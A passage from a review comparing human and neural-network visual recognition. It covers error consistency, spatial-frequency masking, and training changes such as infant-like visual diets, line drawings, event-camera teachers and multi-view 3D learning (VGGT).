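| Extreme | No better than guessing | Excluded |

(The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers, but the abstract, results and discussion all agree with the table.)

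No model came close to the agreement between people in either band. Difficulty also affected which classes people confused with each other more than the type of distortion did. For example, blur and high-pass filtering can be about equally hard at certain strengths, even though the pictures look very different. This is a good reason to report results by difficulty, since a single average can hide a change in the ranking.

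The method is a smaller improvement over the 2021 benchmark than it might seem. The benchmark's scoring already leaves out the conditions that people find hardest, including most of the extreme band. The far band is also loosely defined because few conditions fall into it.

Convolutional networks may rank low in the far band partly because their accuracy there is low. On strongly blurred or noisy pictures, their error consistency with people was close to zero. If they were also close to guessing while people still recognised many of the objects, kappa couldn't have been high. Dividing by the human-to-human value doesn't correct for this.

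A difficulty score also doesn't show whether a model did well because of exposure or some other advantage. All the convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers were trained only on ImageNet, while the CLIP models learned from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures with text. Vision-language models agreed with people exceptionally well on strongly blurred pictures, and blur is common on the web. Their lead could come from the text, the amount of data or practice with blurred pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge gained from language guides these models towards human-like answers, but their comparison can't rule out the other two explanations. A useful follow-up would compare blur with one of the newer distortions at strengths that people find equally hard. If the lead disappeared on the newer distortion, practice would be the most likely explanation.

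## Which non-human cues remain and whether different training removes them

Low error consistency shows that a model and a person fail on different pictures, but not why. A model that recognises cows by the grass behind them and one that recognises them by the texture of their hair could both have an error consistency of 0.28 with people.

To identify a cue, researchers have to damage one kind of image information at a time and compare how much accuracy people and models lose. If models lose much more, they depend on that information more than people do, but this doesn't show how many of their non-human errors come from it. A second experiment has to remove the cue, either from the test images or through training, and check whether the model's errors become more like people's. The blur test on OpenCLIP did this for fine detail. Most work on changing a model's training doesn't include this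 second experiment.

### Masking one band of frequencies

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to photographs in one narrow band of spatial frequencies at a time, from coarse blotches to fine grain. Noise ruins recognition only if it falls in a band the observer relies on, so the test shows which bands those are. The method, critical band masking, comes from research on hearing.

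The team used 1,100 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 classes as the model-vs-human benchmark. They converted the photographs to greyscale and cut their contrast to 20% so they could add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white. The noise filled one of seven frequency bands, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For each band, the team found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven results. The curve's width shows the range of frequencies an observer depends on.

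Fourteen people took the test online, with unlimited time per picture. They depended on a band only one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles across the picture. Earlier studies had found the same width for letters and striped patterns. This surprised the team, because real objects have features of many sizes and might be expected to need a wider band.

The bands of the 76 networks were two to four times as wide as the human band. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so a one-octave band around 40 cycles runs from 28 to 56 cycles, and a two-octave band runs from 20 to 80. A four-octave band would run from 10 to 160, though a 224-pixel picture can hold only 112 cycles. Noise that is too fine or too coarse to affect a person can therefore make a network fail.

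More training data doesn't seem to narrow the band to human width. The 76 networks included BiT-M, Noisy Student and the semi-weakly supervised models, so some had learned from hundreds of millions of pictures. Subramanian and colleagues report that networks of every architecture and training method had a band more than twice as wide as people's.

The width, centre and peak sensitivity of a network's band together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias. But a network can evidently become more human on the cue-conflict test while its band becomes less human. Adversarial training raised shape bias in the 2021 comparison, and here it made the band even wider.

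The study identifies a cue but doesn't show how many errors it causes, because it compares average accuracy in each band rather than agreement on individual images.

### Two estimates of the detail people use

The masking and blur results both indicate that networks use finer detail than people do, but they imply different limits on the detail people use. OpenCLIP's errors were most human-like with a blur 2.5 pixels wide, which leaves about 15% of the contrast at 28 cycles across the picture and about 2% at 40 cycles. This blur therefore removes most of the contrast in the band that people relied on in the masking study.

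Different viewing conditions could explain much of the conflict. In the model-vs-human benchmark, people saw each picture for 200 ms at a width of 3 degrees of visual angle. At that size, detail at 28 to 56 cycles across the picture falls at about 9 to 19 cycles per degree, which is hard to make out in a brief flash. In the masking study, people had unlimited time and used their own screens, where the pictures may well have looked larger.

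If this is right, there is no fixed level of detail that only machines use. A fine pattern could count as a non-human cue when people see the image briefly, but not when they can look for longer. Repeating the masking test with 200 ms exposures and a controlled picture size would show whether the band people use moves towards coarser structure.

### Steering networks towards the human band

A network that relies on the same spatial frequencies as people may still not see as they do. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied convolutional networks trained both to classify pictures and to match activity in a region of the human visual cortex. Networks matched to later regions, which respond to whole objects, resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks.

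The team used the attacks to measure which frequencies each network relied on. An attack can change the pixels only slightly, so the algorithm concentrates its changes at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. The share of the change that falls in an octave therefore shows how much the network relies on that octave. Networks that relied more on the human band were almost always more robust (a rank correlation of 0.98), and those that relied more on the finest octave, from 56 to 112 cycles, tended to be less robust (−0.81).

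Those are only correlations, so the team tried to produce the effect by replacing 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions that kept the structure in a chosen band and scrambled the rest. Steering networks towards the human band did not make them more robust, and sometimes made them less so. Steering them towards coarse structure made them slightly more robust. Neither change made the networks' internal representations much more like those in the human brain.

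Shao and colleagues conclude that reliance on these frequencies is probably a by-product of human-like representations, which suggests that filtering a model's training images may not fix it. But they measured robustness and similarity to brain activity, so training on filtered images might still make a model's errors more human-like.

### Imitating infant vision

Newborns see a blurred, pale, low-contrast world, but networks normally train on sharp pictures from the start. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on pictures that improve as human sight does between birth and age 25. At each simulated age, it blurred the pictures to match visual acuity, faded their colours and removed patterns too faint for someone of that age to detect.

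The last step works on the waves that add up to form the picture. It deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

threshold = P × β × (1 − C) ÷ max(t ÷ λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is age in months. The constant β sets how strict the threshold is at birth, and λ sets how quickly it relaxes. With the team's middle setting of β = 0.0001, a newborn with a sensitivity near 0 loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. Unlike a blur, this threshold can keep fine detail with enough contrast, and it removes faint coarse patterns.

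The team trained three versions of a ResNet-50 that differ in how long and how severe the early stage is. All tests used sharp pictures. The table gives results for networks trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures throughout | 34% | 63.0% |
| Visual diet, set for accuracy | 70% | 65.0% |
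| Visual diet, balanced | 83% | 58.7% |

A third version, set for shape bias, reached 90%. The version set for accuracy is the most impressive because it doubled shape bias without reducing accuracy. These figures are medians over the 16 classes, so they are not strictly comparable with the shape biases in most other studies.

Blur contributed surprisingly little to shape bias. A network trained with only the changes in acuity had a shape bias of 41%, while one trained with only the changes in contrast sensitivity reached 73%. This fits earlier work on training networks with blurred pictures, including a 2024 study by Hojin Jang and Frank Tong. Lu and colleagues describe such networks as more robust than ordinary ones but still far from people in shape bias. Training on blur probably improves error consistency less than blurring the test pictures does because a network trained on both blurred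 and sharp pictures can learn to classify pictures without fine detail but still use it when it is present.

The order of the pictures also affected shape bias. It was lower for most of training when the team shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same mixture of degraded pictures in random order.

The team also tested shape recognition more directly, with IllusionBench. Its pictures show a scene, such as a market or a forest, whose parts are arranged to form the outline of an object. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 9% of the pictures, and the diet version set for shape bias did so in 36%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a small CLIP transformer each named it in 15%. Most of the other models named the scene about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the diet network.

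This is good evidence that the diet teaches a network something about overall shape. It is weaker evidence that CLIP relies on a non-human cue, because the scene is in the picture, so naming it isn't a mistake in the usual sense. The models also had to pick from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is an unnatural way to test a chatbot.

Lu and colleagues tested the balanced network and 20 people on increasingly blurred pictures, and the network's accuracy fell at about the same rate as the people's. Lu and colleagues did not report error consistency, so it is unknown whether the network and the people failed on the same pictures.

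### Training on outlines and edges

Another way to discourage reliance on texture is to train a network on images with little texture. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) automatically converted photographs into line drawings, trained a network to classify the drawings, and then continued training it on the original colour photographs.

On STL-10, a small ten-class dataset, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on photographs from 68.8% to 73.6%. Starting with pictures in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso helped less, so the gain doesn't come just from extra training on altered pictures. On ImageNet, a different network improved only from 67.9% to 68.8%.

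The order of training also matters. A network trained on photographs first and drawings second scored only 13% on photographs, because the second stage overwrote most of what it had learned in the first. The recommended order, drawings first and then photographs, may have the same effect to a lesser degree. A network trained that way classified 30% of the drawings correctly, compared with 63% for one trained on drawings alone.

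There is little evidence on cue use. Li and colleagues plot shape and texture choices for only the seven cue-conflict classes that STL-10 shares with the benchmark. The network whose training started with drawings chose shape more often, but the paper doesn't report overall shape bias or error consistency.

#### Learning from an event camera

An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel. A plain, still surface produces no signal, while an edge that moves across the sensor produces a strong one. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures as a teacher for an ordinary ResNet-34. The student saw normal photographs and learned partly from their labels and partly from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each class:

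loss = (1 − α) × label error + α × T² × mismatch with the teacher

The team set α to 0.2 and T, which softens the probabilities, to 3, so the label error has a weight of 0.8 and the mismatch has a weight of 0.2 × 3² = 1.8.

They compared the student with ResNet-34s trained in other ways. The table's last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when the team added noise nearly as fine as the image resolution allowed.

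| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Loss from fine noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 73.9% | 29.6 |
| Event-camera teacher | 38% | 69.7% | 12.2 |
| Teacher trained on edge maps | 27% | 71.1% | 35.5 |
| Noise added to photographs | 26% | 74.4% | 16.2 |
| Stylized and ordinary pictures | 43% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 66.0% | 1.5 |

The event-camera teacher reduced the student's dependence on very fine detail and on colour. In greyscale, the student kept 93% of its accuracy, compared with 84% for the ordinary network. This brings the student closer to human vision, but it may matter less for large models, since CLIP, like people, lost almost no accuracy without colour in the cue-removal test by Burgert and colleagues.

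But mixing stylized pictures into the training data, a method from 2018, gave a higher shape bias with a smaller loss of accuracy. Kihara and colleagues object that this network has an advantage because the cue-conflict images were also made with style transfer. The objection has some merit, although the two sets of pictures come from different style-transfer methods. The event-camera student did better when the team reused its features for other tasks.

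The student may have become less like a person in how it handles shuffled images. In a version of the experiment with a stronger training recipe, the team cut pictures into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the squares. The ordinary network kept 71% of its accuracy and the student kept 53%. In the cue-removal test, people kept 76% of their accuracy on a finer 6 × 6 grid. The comparison is rough because the tests used different numbers of classes, but people seem to tolerate shuffling better than either network, so depending more on the arrangement of edges does not necessarily make a network more like a person.

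### What these training changes leave untested

All three methods seem to increase shape bias, but the main results don't show whether the networks began to fail on the pictures people find hard.

| Training change | Effect on shape bias | Effect on accuracy | Most training pictures | Error consistency in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual diet | 34% to between 70% and 90% | From a 2-point gain to a 4-point loss in the two versions tabulated above | 1.5 million | No |
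| Line drawings first | Higher on seven classes | 1-point gain on ImageNet | 1.3 million | No |
| Event-camera teacher | 21% to 38% | 4-point loss | 1.3 million | No |

A rise in shape bias can't replace the missing measurement, because shape bias and that measurement moved in opposite directions when Tuli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet. The tests should be easy to run, because the benchmark is public and Kihara and colleagues have released their trained networks.

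It is also unclear whether the methods would work on hundreds of millions of pictures. The event-camera teacher had a smaller effect in the larger networks tested. The visual diet worked in several architectures, including two transformers, but those networks were trained on each picture 300 times. ViT-22B was trained on each picture about three times, so its simulated childhood would have to fit within a single pass through the data. Long training on sharp web pictures afterwards might also restore the use of fine detail. Applying the diet to a CLIP-style model at several data scales would answer both questions.

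### Learning 3D shape from several views

Children see the same objects from many angles as they move around, rather than learning from unrelated photographs, and they have two eyes to judge depth. Some recent models learn from similar information. VGGT, a transformer with about a billion parameters, receives several pictures of one scene and learns to predict where each camera was and how far away each point is.

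*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT on an odd-one-out task. Each trial has two pictures of the same object from different angles and one picture of a different object. The objects include chairs, cars and invented shapes. More than 300 people took the test online.

VGGT had never been trained on this task, so the team used the confidence it already outputs with its depth prediction for each pixel. Training penalises confident errors heavily, but it also penalises low confidence, so the model can't minimise the penalty by predicting low confidence everywhere. Confidence should be high when two pictures show the same object, because their points can be matched. The team gave VGGT the three pictures in pairs and took the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as its answer.

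| Observer | Accuracy (0% = chance, 100% = perfect) |
|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% |
| People | 78.9% |
| DINOv2-L | 28.5% |

VGGT did not differ significantly from people (p = 0.11). VGGT uses DINOv2-L as its first stage, so its advantage over that model must come from what VGGT adds. Part of the advantage may come from the test format, though, because VGGT processes two pictures together while DINOv2 handles each one separately. Three other models trained on several views did not reach the human level, so this kind of training isn't enough by itself.

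VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people found hard. The team sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly the model's confidence separated the matching pair from the others. People were right 63% of the time in the least confident group and 92.5% in the most confident one, and the correlation between model confidence and human accuracy across groups was 0.83. People also took longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers, with average response times ranging from about 3.2 to 4.2 seconds.

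This shows that VGGT and people find the same kinds of trial difficult, which is different from high error consistency and could happen if both struggle whenever two objects are very similar. Averaging over groups also hides disagreement on single trials. Kappa would reveal that disagreement, but the team did not calculate it.

The tasks also differ, which further limits the comparison. People in the model-vs-human benchmark had 200 ms to recognise a distorted picture, and they needed to know what cats in general look like. Here people had several seconds to move their eyes between three clear pictures, and they didn't need to know what the objects were. A model could match the surfaces of one particular chair very well and still use fine texture to tell chairs from ovens. Texture may even help VGGT match points between views.

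VGGT doesn't produce class labels, so researchers can't run the older benchmark on it directly. They could instead train the same simple classifier on features from VGGT and from DINOv2-L, then test both on the distorted pictures. If the VGGT classifier had higher error consistency with humans at a similar accuracy, that would be the first good sign that learning from several views also changes which pictures a model gets wrong.
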